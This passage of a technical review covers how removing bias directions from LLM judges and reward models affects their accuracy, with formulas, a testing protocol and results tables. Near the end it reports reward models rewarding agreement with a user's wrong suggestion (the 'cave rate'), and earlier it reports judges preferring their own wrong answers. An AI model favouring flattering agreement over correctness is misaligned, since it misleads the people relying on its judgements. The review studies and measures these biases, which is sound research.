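For behaviors whose side effects were withheld from the method, its forecasts had a rank correlation of 0.35 to 0.39 with the measured effects, compared with 0.14 to 0.28 for raw cosine similarity. Among the tenth of effects it forecast to be largest, the method got the sign right 68 to 78% of the time. Always guessing the more common sign would have been right 50 to 58% of the time.

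That leaves much unexplained. Noise is not the main limit, since two sets of measurements on different prompts correlated at 0.83 to 0.91. Using the actual change in the hidden states instead of the one W predicts helped only modestly, which suggests that the probes cause most of the remaining error. The method does not predict the size of an effect. It is also worse at finding the largest effects than a simple average of how strongly each behavior reacted to past steering, although that average requires having already steered the model. The main results cover only the 37 to 46 behaviors that the probes could detect reliably.

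### Spillover to other biases

Removing one bias can strengthen another, and Gerych, Parent and colleagues (2026), in *Wring Out the Bias*, derive one way that projection causes this. They studied CLIP, a model that turns images and text into vectors and compares them by cosine similarity. They measure bias as the difference between a vector's similarity to one group and its similarity to another, such as two breeds of dog. Cosine similarity divides by the vector's length. Projecting out a different concept, such as the background of the photograph, shortens the vector from v to v − Pv, where Pv is the part removed. If the two concepts are orthogonal, this multiplies the breed bias by

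|v| / |v − Pv|,

which is greater than 1 whenever the projection removes anything. If they are not orthogonal, a second term can increase or reduce the bias.

Something similar should happen in an evaluator, because transformers typically rescale the hidden state to a standard size before each layer's computation. But removing one direction probably has a small effect. If the component along the bias direction is 10% as long as the whole hidden state, removing it causes the rescaling to enlarge the rest by a factor of 1.005. For that factor to reach 1.25, the component would have to be 60% as long as the hidden state.

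The researchers propose a rotation called WRING, which replaces the part that projection removes with a vector of equal length that is equally similar to every group. This leaves biases orthogonal to the targeted one unchanged, and in image searches it changed untargeted biases much less than projection did. In a hair color classification test after gender debiasing, both methods widened accuracy gaps between other groups. The gap between age groups grew from 1.6 points to 5.1 with projection and 4.1 with WRING, while the gap between skin tones grew from 5.3 to 6.4 with projection and 8.9 with WRING.

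In language models, the broadest test of spillover comes from Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025), in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*. They applied four debiasing methods to ten models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, each time targeting stereotypes about gender, race, religion or profession. Two of the methods were full-strength projections, one at a single layer and one at the last five layers. The other two edited the model's weights or added an instruction to the prompt. After each of the 160 runs, the researchers measured all four kinds of stereotype with

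ICAT = LMS × min(SS, 100 − SS) / 50.

LMS is the percentage of examples in which the model prefers a sensible continuation to an unrelated one, and SS is the percentage in which it prefers a stereotype to its opposite. A coherent model that favors neither the stereotype nor its opposite gets a combined score of 100. The targeted score improved significantly in 20.6% of runs, while untargeted scores became significantly worse in 31.5% of checks.

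These figures do not measure how often bias itself spread, because a lower ICAT can also mean that the model became less coherent. The 31.5% also pools all four methods. The projections usually failed at their main task: the single-layer version reduced the targeted stereotype score in only 35% of runs, and the five-layer version in 42.5%. This may be because Chand and colleagues estimated each direction from the final layer but also removed it from earlier layers, where the concept may have a different direction. Religion showed the largest spillovers, both good and bad, but had only 78 test examples. The benchmark, StereoSet, also has known flaws, including doubtful examples of stereotypes.

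The study is still a good reason to measure biases that an edit does not target.

### The part of the model that judges

In *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026) looked for the components that LLM judges use to reach a verdict. They studied five open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. Each model rated pairs of inputs with opposite correct ratings, such as a grammatical and an ungrammatical sentence, and the researchers estimated how much each connection between components contributed to the difference in rating. They then repeated the analysis with the task changed to ask for a label, such as yes or no, instead of a rating.

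Some components mattered in both versions, and the researchers call this shared core the Latent Evaluator. It lies mostly in the middle and late layers. The models use many of the same components for tasks as different as judging grammar and judging the helpfulness of an answer. Judgment depends on a small part of the network. In 21 of the 25 combinations of model and task, restoring at most 200 connections recovered nearly all of the difference in rating.

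When the researchers disabled connections in the core one by one, accuracy often stayed fairly stable up to a point and then collapsed. On one task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, disabling just the single most important connection often lowered accuracy. A small edit that appears harmless may therefore have left a judge close to the point where its accuracy collapses.

To check whether the core does anything besides judging, the researchers set the outputs of its components to zero and tested the models' knowledge. As a control, they did the same to an equal number of random components of the same types outside the core. The table shows percent accuracy on MMLU's clinical knowledge questions.

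| Model | Intact | Core removed | Random components removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 78 | 48 | 20 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76 | 47 | 22 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 79 | 18 | 56 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 88 | 85 | 63 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 79 | 82 | 80 |

In four of the models, removing the core harmed knowledge less than removing random components, or did not harm it at all. The same was true on four other knowledge tests, with one near tie. Judging is therefore partly separate from knowledge in these models, but the two smallest still lost about 30 points. The control may also exaggerate the separation, because the random components could come from early layers, which may matter more for everything the model does.

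Gemma-3-12B was the exception. Removing only the three attention heads (components that move information between tokens) in its core lowered its scores on three MMLU subjects by 14 to 18 points, while removing three random heads had no effect. An edit that disturbs judgment in this model could also damage knowledge it needs to check answers.

### Why random perturbations lower ratings

Feldhus and colleagues also estimated a judgment direction for each component in the core, by averaging the difference in its output between inputs that deserve high and low ratings. Adding twice this difference raised ratings, even on tasks other than the one used to estimate it. In one test on Gemma-3-12B, it raised the average rating from 3.44 to 4.61 on a five-point scale, while ten sets of random vectors of the same lengths lowered it to between 1.80 and 2.21. In a second test, the judgment directions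 raised the average from 3.48 to 3.82, and the random vectors lowered it to between 1.90 and 2.80.

All 20 runs with random vectors lowered the rating. If the vectors had worked through their overlap with the judgment direction, about half of the runs would have raised it, because a random vector is as likely to point towards higher ratings as towards lower ones. More likely, the vectors pushed the hidden states away from the states that the later layers had learned to process, and the disrupted judge defaulted to low ratings. The experiment measured ratings, not accuracy, so we do not know how many verdicts became wrong.

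The size of the change probably explains why this result differs from earlier ones. Random steering in Ong and colleagues' experiments and erasing random directions in the tests of LEACE both had almost no effect. Ong and colleagues kept their steering within a range that left the text intact. Erasure can remove only what a hidden state already contains, and in a state with 4,096 entries, the part along a random direction is typically about 1/64 as long as the whole state. Feldhus and colleagues, by contrast, added large vectors to several components at once. The damage therefore depends on an edit's size as well as its direction, so random edits of equal size are a useful control when testing a debiased evaluator.

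### Checking the overlap before an edit

Measuring how far the bias direction overlaps the judgment direction may be a useful quick check before removing a bias. This check is inferred from the studies above and is not an established test.

As before, γ is the difference between the mean hidden states of good and bad answers. The two groups should match in the biasing cue, or γ will partly point along the cue itself. If a linear readout with weights a follows the edit directly, full projection along a bias direction v of length 1 reduces the average score gap between good and bad answers by

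(a · v)(v · γ).

The first factor is the effect of v on the score. If this effect is zero, the projection does no damage but also removes no bias. The second factor is the overlap between v and judgment. In the first section's example, a = (1, 0.5), v = (0.6, 0.8) and correctness lies along (1, 0). If good and bad answers differ by 1 in that direction, their scores also differ by 1, and the projection reduces this gap by 1.0 × 0.6 = 0.6. Removing the bias would also remove 60% of the score gap that lets the evaluator separate good answers from bad ones.

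A researcher can judge whether an overlap is large by comparing it with the overlaps between γ and the directions of unrelated concepts. Comparing it with random directions instead would make too many overlaps look large, because directions estimated from the same model tend to share its dominant patterns.

The check is less reliable in earlier layers, where similarity between directions is a poor guide to side effects. A better check there would carry v forward with a map like W and compare the result with the judgment direction at a later layer. Even then, a small overlap would not rule out damage from nonlinear computation. If the overlap is large, a partial projection or SPLINCE would keep more of the gap between good and bad answers.

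## How to test whether a debiased evaluator still grades accurately

A check made before the edit can only predict the damage. To measure it, a researcher has the evaluator grade the same answers before and after the edit, then compares both sets of verdicts with the correct ones. Comparing only overall accuracy can hide most of what changed.

### Why overall accuracy misleads

Suppose an evaluator favors a cue such as length, and a test contains 1,000 pairs of answers in which only one answer has the cue. The bias helps in the 700 pairs where the better answer has the cue and hurts in the other 300, where the worse answer has it. An edit then weakens the bias.

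| Which answer has the cue | Pairs | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| The better one | 700 | 630 (90%) | 560 (80%) |
| The worse one | 300 | 150 (50%) | 220 (73%) |
| All pairs | 1,000 | 780 (78%) | 780 (78%) |

Accuracy stays at 78% because the evaluator gains 70 correct verdicts and loses 70 others. At least 140 verdicts have changed, and as many as 440 could have, because gains and losses can also cancel within each row.

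The tie depends on how often the better answer has the cue. If it had the cue in 60% of pairs, the same edit would have raised accuracy from 74% to 77%. At 80%, the edit would have lowered accuracy from 82% to 79%. This share varies in real datasets too. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) cites figures from open preference datasets in which the longer answer is preferred in 56 to 63% of pairs.

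Their own experiment gave results close to the example. They retrained a reward model on reweighted pairs to reduce its preference for long and heavily formatted answers. Accuracy rose by 14.2 points where that preference had favored the wrong answer and fell by 14.0 points where it had favored the right one. Overall accuracy changed by only 0.4 points.

### Splitting the test by cue

The remedy is to report results separately for three groups of pairs. In cue-aligned pairs, only the better answer has the cue. In cue-opposed pairs, only the worse answer has it. In cue-matched pairs, both have it or neither does.

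*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tests reward models using this division. It covers chat, code, mathematics and safety. Each prompt has one good and one bad answer, and GPT-4o produced three versions of each: a concise one, a detailed one in plain text and a detailed one with Markdown formatting. Pairing every good version with every bad version gives nine comparisons per prompt, divided equally into three splits. The good answer has the richer style in the easy split, the styles are equal in the normal split, and the bad answer has the richer style in the hard split.

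On a question about Schrödinger's cat, a reward model gave 4.48 to a correct answer and 4.47 to a copy that wrongly named entanglement instead of superposition. A longer version of the wrong answer got 4.66. The error lowered the score by only 0.01, while the extra length raised it by 0.19.

The table shows percent accuracy for three of the models that Liu and colleagues tested in 2024.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
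|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 70.1 |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 84.0 | 73.2 | 53.0 | 70.0 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 | 64.8 |

Skywork and URM have almost the same average, but on the hard split Skywork scored below chance and URM slightly above it. SOLAR did best on the hard split, so it apparently gave higher scores to plain answers. The names "easy" and "hard" fit only evaluators that reward length and formatting.

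Matched pairs give the cleanest measure of an edited evaluator's judgment, because the cue can neither help nor hurt. However, they can miss overcorrection. In the earlier example of global erasure, the penalty on answers with the cue lowered accuracy on aligned pairs from 92% to 76% but left accuracy on matched pairs at 92%. If the pairs are otherwise comparable, lower accuracy on aligned pairs than on matched pairs is therefore a sign of overcorrection. The retrained model of Wang and colleagues scored 73.6% on the easy split, 69.1% on the normal split and 56.6% on the hard split, so its bias had shrunk without reversing.

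Results on opposed pairs alone, where the cue favors the worse answer, give little evidence of how much an edit harms accuracy. In *BIASREDUCER*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) edited the readouts of five reward models and reported an average gain of 8.3 points on RM-Bench's hard split. Their other two main test sets also put the cue mostly on the worse answer. They chose the strength of each edit to limit the loss of accuracy on ordinary validation pairs, but the reported gains would be the same whether accuracy on aligned pairs had fallen by 2 points or 20.

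### Counting the verdicts that a cue overturns

JudgeBiasBench, the benchmark that Zhou and colleagues used for the results in the first section, compares two versions of each pair. For cues of style, such as length or confident wording, a language model adds the cue to the worse answer and weakens it in the better one. The evaluator grades the pair before and after this change. Its bias sensitivity rate is

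BSR = (correct verdicts that became wrong) / (verdicts that were correct originally).

The rate leaves out verdicts that were wrong from the start, so an evaluator does not look biased merely because it cannot do the task.

An edit can improve this rate by making the evaluator worse. Suppose an evaluator judges 80 of 100 original pairs correctly and the cue overturns 20 of those verdicts, a rate of 25%. An edit then makes the evaluator wrong on the same 20 pairs even without the cue. The cue overturns none of the 60 verdicts that are still correct, so the rate falls to zero even though accuracy on the original pairs has fallen from 80% to 60%. The rate means little unless the researcher also reports that accuracy.

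The rate also counts flips in one direction only. For the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the added cues turned 288 correct verdicts wrong and 243 wrong verdicts correct. Its rate is about 11%, but the net loss is 45 correct verdicts out of 3,004, or 1.5 percentage points. A McNemar test, which checks whether flips in the two directions differ by more than chance, gave p = 0.056. Much of that 11% may therefore be instability under rewriting instead of bias. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the cues turned 1,087 correct verdicts wrong and only 118 wrong verdicts correct, so instability alone is an unlikely explanation.

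### How large a loss the test can exclude

If the edited evaluator scores slightly below the original and the difference is not statistically significant, the edit may still have done harm, because a small test can miss even a large loss. Medical studies often mistake a failure to find a difference for evidence of equivalence. *Evaluating rural health outcomes* cites a review of 88 studies from 1992 to 1996 that investigated or claimed equivalence, 67% of which based the claim on such a failure.

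A non-inferiority test reverses the usual presumption that the edit had no effect. The researcher chooses a margin m, the largest acceptable loss of accuracy, and presumes that the edit reduced accuracy by at least m until the data rule that out.

The calculation uses the fact that both versions of the evaluator grade the same pairs. For each pair, let d be −1 if a correct verdict became wrong, +1 if a wrong one became correct and 0 if nothing changed. The average of d is the change in accuracy, D. Since d² is 1 for every changed verdict and 0 for the rest, the standard error of D is about √(p/n), where p is the flip rate and n the number of pairs. The edited evaluator passes a one-sided 5% test if

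D − 1.645 √(p/n) > −m.

If the edit has no true effect on accuracy, D will be above −0.842 standard errors 80% of the time. To pass with that probability, the test needs

n = ((1.645 + 0.842) √p / m)².

With a flip rate of 14%, a margin of 5 points requires (2.487 × 0.374 / 0.05)² ≈ 350 pairs. A margin of 1 point requires (2.487 × 0.374 / 0.01)² ≈ 8,700 pairs, because halving the margin quadruples the number needed.

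These numbers of pairs are minimums because they assume that the edit doesn't lower accuracy. If it lowers accuracy by 1 point, a margin of 2 points leaves only 1 point to spare, and the test needs about 8,700 pairs instead of 2,200.

The formula comes from *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026), which applies it to models compressed to save memory. The paper presents it for equivalence tests, which must rule out a large gain in accuracy as well as a large loss. With these sample sizes, an equivalence test would succeed only about 60% of the time. An edited evaluator needs only the one-sided test, because a gain in accuracy is not a problem.

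The flip rate has to be measured in a pilot run, because the difficulty of the test predicts it poorly. In Singh's data, compression typically changed whether a model was right on 14% of MMLU questions but on only 4.8% of questions in GPQA, a harder science exam. Equal scores don't rule out flips either. Of 1,707 comparisons between a compressed model and its original, 145 showed exactly the same accuracy, and in 128 of those the two models were right on different questions.

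In the example with 1,000 pairs, D is 0 and p is 14%, so the lower limit is −1.645 × √(0.14/1000), or −1.9 points, and the edited evaluator would pass with a margin of 2 points. On the 700 aligned pairs, D is −10 points and the lower limit is about −12, so it would fail the same margin. The researcher therefore has to decide in advance which pairs the margin applies to. Removing a bias that had been helping on aligned pairs loses some accuracy there, so no debiased evaluator could pass a strict margin on those pairs. It makes more sense to apply the margin to matched pairs, and separately to the mix of pairs that the evaluator will grade in use.

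RM-Bench has 1,327 prompts. With a flip rate of 14% and one matched pair from each prompt, it can rule out a loss of about 2.6 points or more. Its 129 chat prompts alone can rule out only a loss of about 8 points or more. Each prompt supplies three matched pairs, but these are versions of the same two answers, so the extra pairs add less information than new prompts would.

### Choosing the margin

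An evaluator still grades accurately if its loss in accuracy stays within a margin, which should depend on how the evaluator is used. Losing a few points is acceptable for a judge that filters out gibberish, but not for one that ranks closely matched models. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) notes that in a snapshot of the top ten models on the AlpacaEval leaderboard, neighbors typically differed by about 1 point in win rate.

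A researcher who has seen the results can nearly always find a margin that the model passes. *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026) uses a margin of 3 points, and *PRISM* (2026), a study of activation edits in models that call software tools, uses 7 points. Both disclose that the margin was set after the data came in, and *PRISM* labels its result exploratory for that reason. Singh audited 16 claims that a compressed model was as good as its original and found that no source had set a numerical margin in advance.

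Medical researchers have used non-inferiority tests for longer, but they do not always use them properly either. *Using Noninferiority Tests to Evaluate Telemedicine and E-Health Services* reviewed 16 articles. Four set no margin, and four more did not justify theirs. Seven tested only for a difference and claimed non-inferiority when they found no difference.

### Where the correct grades come from

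All these calculations assume that the reference grades are correct. If those grades share the evaluator's bias, removing the bias will look like a loss of accuracy.

Answer keys and unit tests are the safest way to decide which answers are correct because they don't depend on anyone's taste. RM-Bench uses them for mathematics and code. Their results can still depend on format, since a program has to extract the final answer from the text before comparing it with the key. Singh raised one model's measured accuracy on school mathematics problems from 23% to 57% by changing only the extraction rule. A rule that recognises only neatly formatted answers would mark correct but untidy ones as wrong, and an evaluator biased towards formatting would then seem accurate.

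Human graders can judge open-ended answers, but they disagree with one another and may also favor long answers. Awuni and colleagues had three researchers label 400 pairs of answers, then excluded one researcher's labels for poor quality. The other two researchers agreed on 266 pairs. Their kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and has a maximum of 1, was 0.48.

Labelling errors make a loss in accuracy look smaller, even when they are unbiased. If a share e of the labels is wrong at random, the measured change in accuracy is the true change multiplied by 1 − 2e. With 10% of labels wrong, a true loss of 5 points appears as 4. Ruling out a 5-point loss then takes about 540 pairs, instead of the 350 needed with correct labels.

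Panels of other language models are cheap to run, and a majority vote removes some individual errors but not a bias that most members share. Awuni and colleagues had four families of open models judge answers from the same four families. Judges from each family supported that family's answers more than other judges did, by 3.4 to 8.4 points. Compared with a panel balanced across families, other panels changed 18.5% of outcomes. When the researchers swapped the order of the two answers, the judges named a different winner in 55% of pairs. A panel for testing a debiased evaluator should therefore exclude the evaluator's own family and see each pair in both orders. Its verdicts should also be checked against human ratings. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) compared an automatic judge with human raters and found the agreement too poor to rely on the judge's verdicts.

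Many tests combine these sources, and combining them can introduce another bias. JudgeBiasBench starts from human preferences. After inserting a cue into an answer, Zhou and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro grade the pair, and they dropped the pair if the verdict no longer matched the human one. For length, this left 291 of 500 pairs. In some of the discarded pairs, the rewriting had probably changed which answer was better. In others, Gemini may have chosen the longer answer because of its length, in which case the benchmark lost the pairs where length most sways a judge.

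### Separating self-preference from poor grading

Measuring self-preference requires a separate baseline. A judge often prefers its own wrong answer to a correct one, but a judge that failed to solve a problem may also be unable to recognise the solution, and might have picked a wrong answer from any source.

*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, which appeared in January 2026, proposes a control called the evaluator quality baseline:

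1. Find questions on which the judge's own answer is wrong and a reference answer is right.
2. Record the probability that the judge votes for its own answer over the reference.
3. Replace the judge's answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question, and record the probability again.
4. Subtract the second probability from the first and average over the questions.

Only the excess counts as self-preference, because none of the answers in step 3 are the judge's own. For subjective tasks, an answer is "wrong" if a panel or another grader considered it worse than the reference.

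The baseline accounted for an average of 89.6% of the self-preference measured in reproductions of four earlier studies. On competition mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B gave its own wrong answers a probability of 33% and other models' wrong answers slightly more. Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers a probability of 54%, 20 points more than it gave to other models' wrong answers. That difference is statistically significant, but it is based on only 20 problems.

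The baseline may also subtract too much. If the substitute answer comes from a model in the judge's own family, the judge may favor its style too, and the difference will understate the preference. Using only substitutes that share the judge's wrong answer produced consistent results, but it does not address this problem.

For an edited judge, both probabilities matter, because the difference between them would disappear whether the edit removed only self-preference or reduced the judge to guessing. Qwen's figures are 54% for its own wrong answers and about 34% for those of others. The first kind of edit would lower the 54% to about 34% without changing the other figure, while the second would move both to 50%.

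### Controls

If accuracy falls after an edit, the cause may be the loss of the bias direction or simply the disturbance from editing the model at all. Repeating the edit with random directions of equal size distinguishes the two. If the random edits lower accuracy as much, the disturbance is the cause, and a gentler edit or a different layer may avoid the drop. If they don't lower accuracy, the drop comes from removing information that the bias direction carries.

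One random direction is not enough as a control. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a single random direction shifted the measured behavior by 6.6 and 7.8 points at two high strengths. With 19 random directions, the bias direction has a 5% chance of ranking first by luck.

Matching the size of an erasure takes some care because a hidden state's component along any single random direction is usually very small. If a state has 4,096 entries and its component along the bias direction is a tenth of its length, a researcher has to erase about 41 random directions to remove the same amount, since √(41/4096) ≈ 0.1. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) uses a similar control, in which the researchers add other features to the erased set until the total removed has the right length.

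Edits of equal length can disturb a model to different degrees, so Luo and colleagues adjusted their edits until all of them changed the model's predictions on neutral text by the same amount, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predictions before and after each edit. A reward model produces no text, but its edits could be matched by the average change in score on neutral answers.

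Random directions are also a weak control, because in a space with thousands of dimensions they are nearly perpendicular to any direction of interest. Directions with some meaning are a stricter control. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) compared a direction for one task with others of equal length. In a Qwen model, the intended direction had an effect of 0.54 and a random direction had an effect of 0.18, but three other structured directions had effects of 0.61 to 0.67. A random control alone would have made the effect look specific to the intended direction. For an evaluator, suitable comparisons include directions for an answer's topic or for another cue.

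Luo and colleagues compared a steering direction with 320 random directions and with 320 directions rebuilt after randomly reversing which member of each contrast pair counted as positive. None of the random directions matched the original's effect, but four of the rebuilt ones exceeded it. All four were similar to the original (cosines of 0.80 to 0.93), so they are weak evidence against it. This kind of control is informative only if the researcher also reports how similar the control directions are to the original.

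Testing several strengths shows whether accuracy starts to fall before the bias is gone, and it reduces the risk of relying on one lucky setting. But the strength has to be chosen before the final test. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) steered seven behaviors in four models. For each, Raj chose the strength with the largest effect whose estimated loss on three benchmarks, allowing for sampling error, stayed within a set limit. Raj then repeated the measurement on new questions. With a limit of 1 point, only 37.5% of the chosen edits still had their intended effect and stayed within the limit. With a limit of 3 points, 72.7% did.

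Some of the failures at 1 point may be due to having too few questions. By the formula above, an edit has an 80% chance of passing a single test only if it changes at most about 2.4% of the answers on the two benchmarks with 1,500 new questions, or about 1.9% on the third, which had 1,172. Part of the gap probably also comes from the selection, since picking the best setting on one sample favors settings that did well there by chance.

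The best edit strength also depends on the test set. Liu, Miao and colleagues found that full-strength edits gained 7.7 points on RM-Bench's hard split, while strengths chosen on validation data gained 6.2. The strengths chosen on validation data did better on the other two test sets.

Testing on held-out domains shows whether an edit works only on data like those used to fit it. Wang and colleagues' retrained model did much worse on safe requests that merely sound dangerous, but the overall score did not show this. When Luo and colleagues tested their steering directions on an independent set of questions, the effect on the gap between scores carried over in only one model, and the effect on accuracy in none.

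An edit can make a reward model's scores less accurate without changing its rankings. If the edit halves every score gap, for example, a gap of 2 becomes a gap of 1, and the implied probability that the favored answer is better drops from 88% to 73%. To test calibration, researchers can group pairs by this probability and check how often the favored answer is right in each group. If every score gap is off by the same factor, rescaling the scores corrects the probabilities without changing any ranking. For a judge that scores on a fixed scale, researchers can compare its average scores with the correct ones, since a uniform drop of one point could push good answers below a cut-off.

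Tests of unrelated abilities matter mainly for LLM judges, which must follow instructions and often reason before giving a verdict. The choice of tests matters because Raj found that edits which passed his three benchmarks could still harm other abilities, of which he checked school mathematics and text prediction. A judge that grades mathematics should be tested on arithmetic, and any judge should be tested on whether it still returns verdicts in the required format.

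### A compact protocol

1. Before seeing any results, write down the margin, the mix of pairs expected in use and the pairs to which the margin applies.
2. Obtain correct grades from a source that is unlikely to share the bias. Keep separate data for fitting the direction, choosing the strength and running the final test.
3. Run the unedited evaluator twice to measure how many verdicts change by themselves. If it compares pairs, use both orders every time.
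4. Estimate the flip rate p in a pilot run and calculate the number of pairs from n = (2.487 √p / m)², using a smaller m if some of the labels are wrong.
5. Try several strengths on the validation data, choose one and freeze it.
6. Run the final test once. For aligned, matched and opposed pairs, report accuracy before and after the edit and the number of flips in each direction.
7. Apply the non-inferiority test to the matched pairs and to the expected mix. Check that aligned accuracy has not fallen below matched accuracy.
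8. Repeat the edit with at least 19 random directions and a few meaningful ones, matched for their effect on neutral answers.
9. Check held-out domains, calibration, unrelated abilities and biases that the edit did not target. For self-preference, add the evaluator quality baseline.
10. If the evaluator will train another model, test that model's answers too.
11. Publish the individual verdicts, so that others can recount the flips and apply a margin of their own.

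## Results on reward models

The most detailed evidence on removing bias directions from reward models comes from Fein and colleagues. Their edits hardly changed accuracy on a general benchmark, but the effects varied widely by bias. Removing a length direction left the stronger models' judgment intact, while removing an agreement direction also removed most of the benefit of a correct hint from the user.

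### The models and the edit

Four of the five reward models they edited are recent. Three belong to the Skywork-Reward-V2 series and were trained the same way, but start from different language models: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B. The fourth, from the Allen Institute for AI (AllenAI), also starts from Llama-3.1-8B. The fifth is an older model from the OpenAssistant project, built on the DeBERTa network.

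For each bias, the researchers took the difference of means between two sets of examples and projected it out of the final hidden state at the last token. They applied the projection at full strength in every experiment except one on stated confidence. When removing several directions at once, they first made the directions perpendicular to each other so that the edit would not subtract any component twice.

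This edit comes immediately before the readout. If the readout is linear with weights a, and p is the bias direction, the edited score is

a · (h − (p · h) p) = (a − (a · p) p) · h.

The edit is therefore equivalent to changing the readout's weights. No later layers process the edited hidden states, which rules out much of the unintended damage that edits to earlier layers cause by giving later layers unfamiliar inputs. Any accuracy the model loses must come from removing information along p that the readout had been using.

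The length examples pair a correct solution to a school mathematics problem with a wordier version of it. For uncertainty, one version opens with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" and the other states the answer directly. For position, the same answer appears at different places in a list of options. In all three cases, both versions are equally correct, so the association β between cue and quality is zero. In the agreement examples, however, the question and the user's stated opinion stay fixed while the answer changes. One answer may be right and the other wrong, so the estimated direction can partly reflect correctness.

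### Length and position

To test the length edit, the researchers paired the concise and verbose correct solutions described earlier with incorrect ones that averaged 184 words. The table shows how often each model picked the correct solution, in percent.

| Reward model | Concise, before | Concise, after | Verbose, before | Verbose, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9 | 84.5 | 71.0 | 81.4 |
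| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2 | 81.9 | 56.2 | 75.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3 | 78.9 | 67.5 | 75.9 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2 | 75.3 | 67.7 | 69.8 |
| DeBERTa | 49.5 | 45.8 | 83.7 | 46.6 |

The four newer models penalise length. In three of them, the edit closed about three quarters of the gap between concise and verbose solutions. In the fourth, Skywork-Llama-8B, it closed about a quarter, and the change was not statistically significant. Accuracy on concise solutions, which are about as long as the incorrect ones, changed by less than a point in all four models, so the edit did not visibly harm their judgment on this task.

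The edit removed DeBERTa's bias toward length almost completely and revealed that the model could not tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. It had scored 83.7% on verbose solutions only because of their length.

The test contains no verbose incorrect solutions. A model that penalises length has an advantage on those, and the edit reduces that advantage. On a balanced set that included such solutions, the newer models would therefore gain less than the table suggests.

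The effect on other kinds of prompts is harder to interpret. On RewardBench 2, a benchmark that covers chat, safety and reasoning, the edit reduced the correlation between DeBERTa's scores and answer length from 0.61 to 0.07. In the newer models, the correlation was between 0.27 and 0.47 before the edit, which raised it, most of all in AllenAI-Llama-8B (from 0.37 to 0.44). Fein and colleagues interpret the increase as the removal of an overcorrection. That is right if longer answers in the benchmark tend to be better. But these models might give longer answers lower scores in mathematics and higher scores elsewhere, in which case removing a direction fitted on mathematics would strengthen the bias on other prompts. The correlations alone are not enough to tell which explanation is correct.

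Position bias shrank sharply only where it had been large. The researchers measured it by moving the correct option on mathematics questions among positions A to D. The standard deviation of DeBERTa's accuracy across the four positions fell from 27.7 points to 4.3, while Skywork-Llama-8B's stayed at about 7.6.

### Hedging and stated confidence

Hedging a correct answer lowered the models' accuracy by 9 to 31 points before the edit. After the edit, the effect ranged from a 1.8-point drop to a 3.6-point gain, so the average bias had almost disappeared.

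The edit also revealed a relationship that the bias had masked between Skywork-Llama-8B's accuracy and its preference for direct answers. On MMLU, the model originally preferred a direct correct answer to a hedged one 99.7% of the time when it had ranked the options correctly, and 98.6% of the time when it had not. After the edit, these figures were 65.4% and 33.7%.

By the researchers' own standard, however, a model that knows the answer should prefer the direct version. The unedited model almost always did on the questions it could answer, while the edited one preferred the hedged version on about a third of them. Projection brings the average effect of hedging close to zero, but hedging should lower the score on questions that the evaluator can judge for itself.

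The experiment on stated confidence, which the first section described for two models, shows the clearest loss of legitimate signal. The table shows how the confidence label that each model scored highest (low, medium or high) correlated with whether the model had found the right answer. A higher correlation means the model more reliably rewards confidence when it has found the right answer. The researchers removed one direction for each of the three levels, at several strengths.

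| Reward model | No edit | Strength 0.5 | Strength 1.0 | Strength 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.01 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.13 | −0.01 |
| DeBERTa | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

Full removal more than doubled the correlation in Skywork-Qwen-8B and cut it by more than half in both Llama models, which had the highest correlations before removal. The confidence directions in the Llama models evidently encoded information about the answer as well as a general preference for confident statements, and full removal erased both. In the Qwen models, the general preference apparently dominated.

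Half strength never lowered the correlation, and it produced a clear gain in two models. It is the safer setting when there is no labelled data for choosing a strength for each model. However, it produced almost none of the possible gain in Skywork-Qwen-0.6B, which improved only at full strength.

Strength 1.5 nearly eliminated the correlation in all four newer models, probably because it overcorrects. Under the projection formula, half of the original component remains with its sign reversed, so a readout that used to reward confident wording now penalises it. The model may then prefer "low" nearly every time, which is as uninformative as nearly always preferring "high".

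### Agreement with the user

To measure agreement, the researchers added a user's suggested answer to multiple-choice questions. The cave rate is how often a model switched from a right answer to a wrong suggestion, and the help rate is how often it switched from a wrong answer to a right suggestion. The table shows each rate as a percentage, averaged over four sets of questions.

| Reward model | Cave rate, before | Cave rate, after | Help rate, before | Help rate, after |
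|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 25.8 | 18.3 | 43.6 | 25.7 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 29.3 | 24.5 | 39.2 | 26.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 45.6 | 34.8 | 47.3 | 25.6 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 51.9 | 50.1 | 81.8 | 28.0 |
| DeBERTa | 67.3 | 64.4 | 43.5 | 29.0 |

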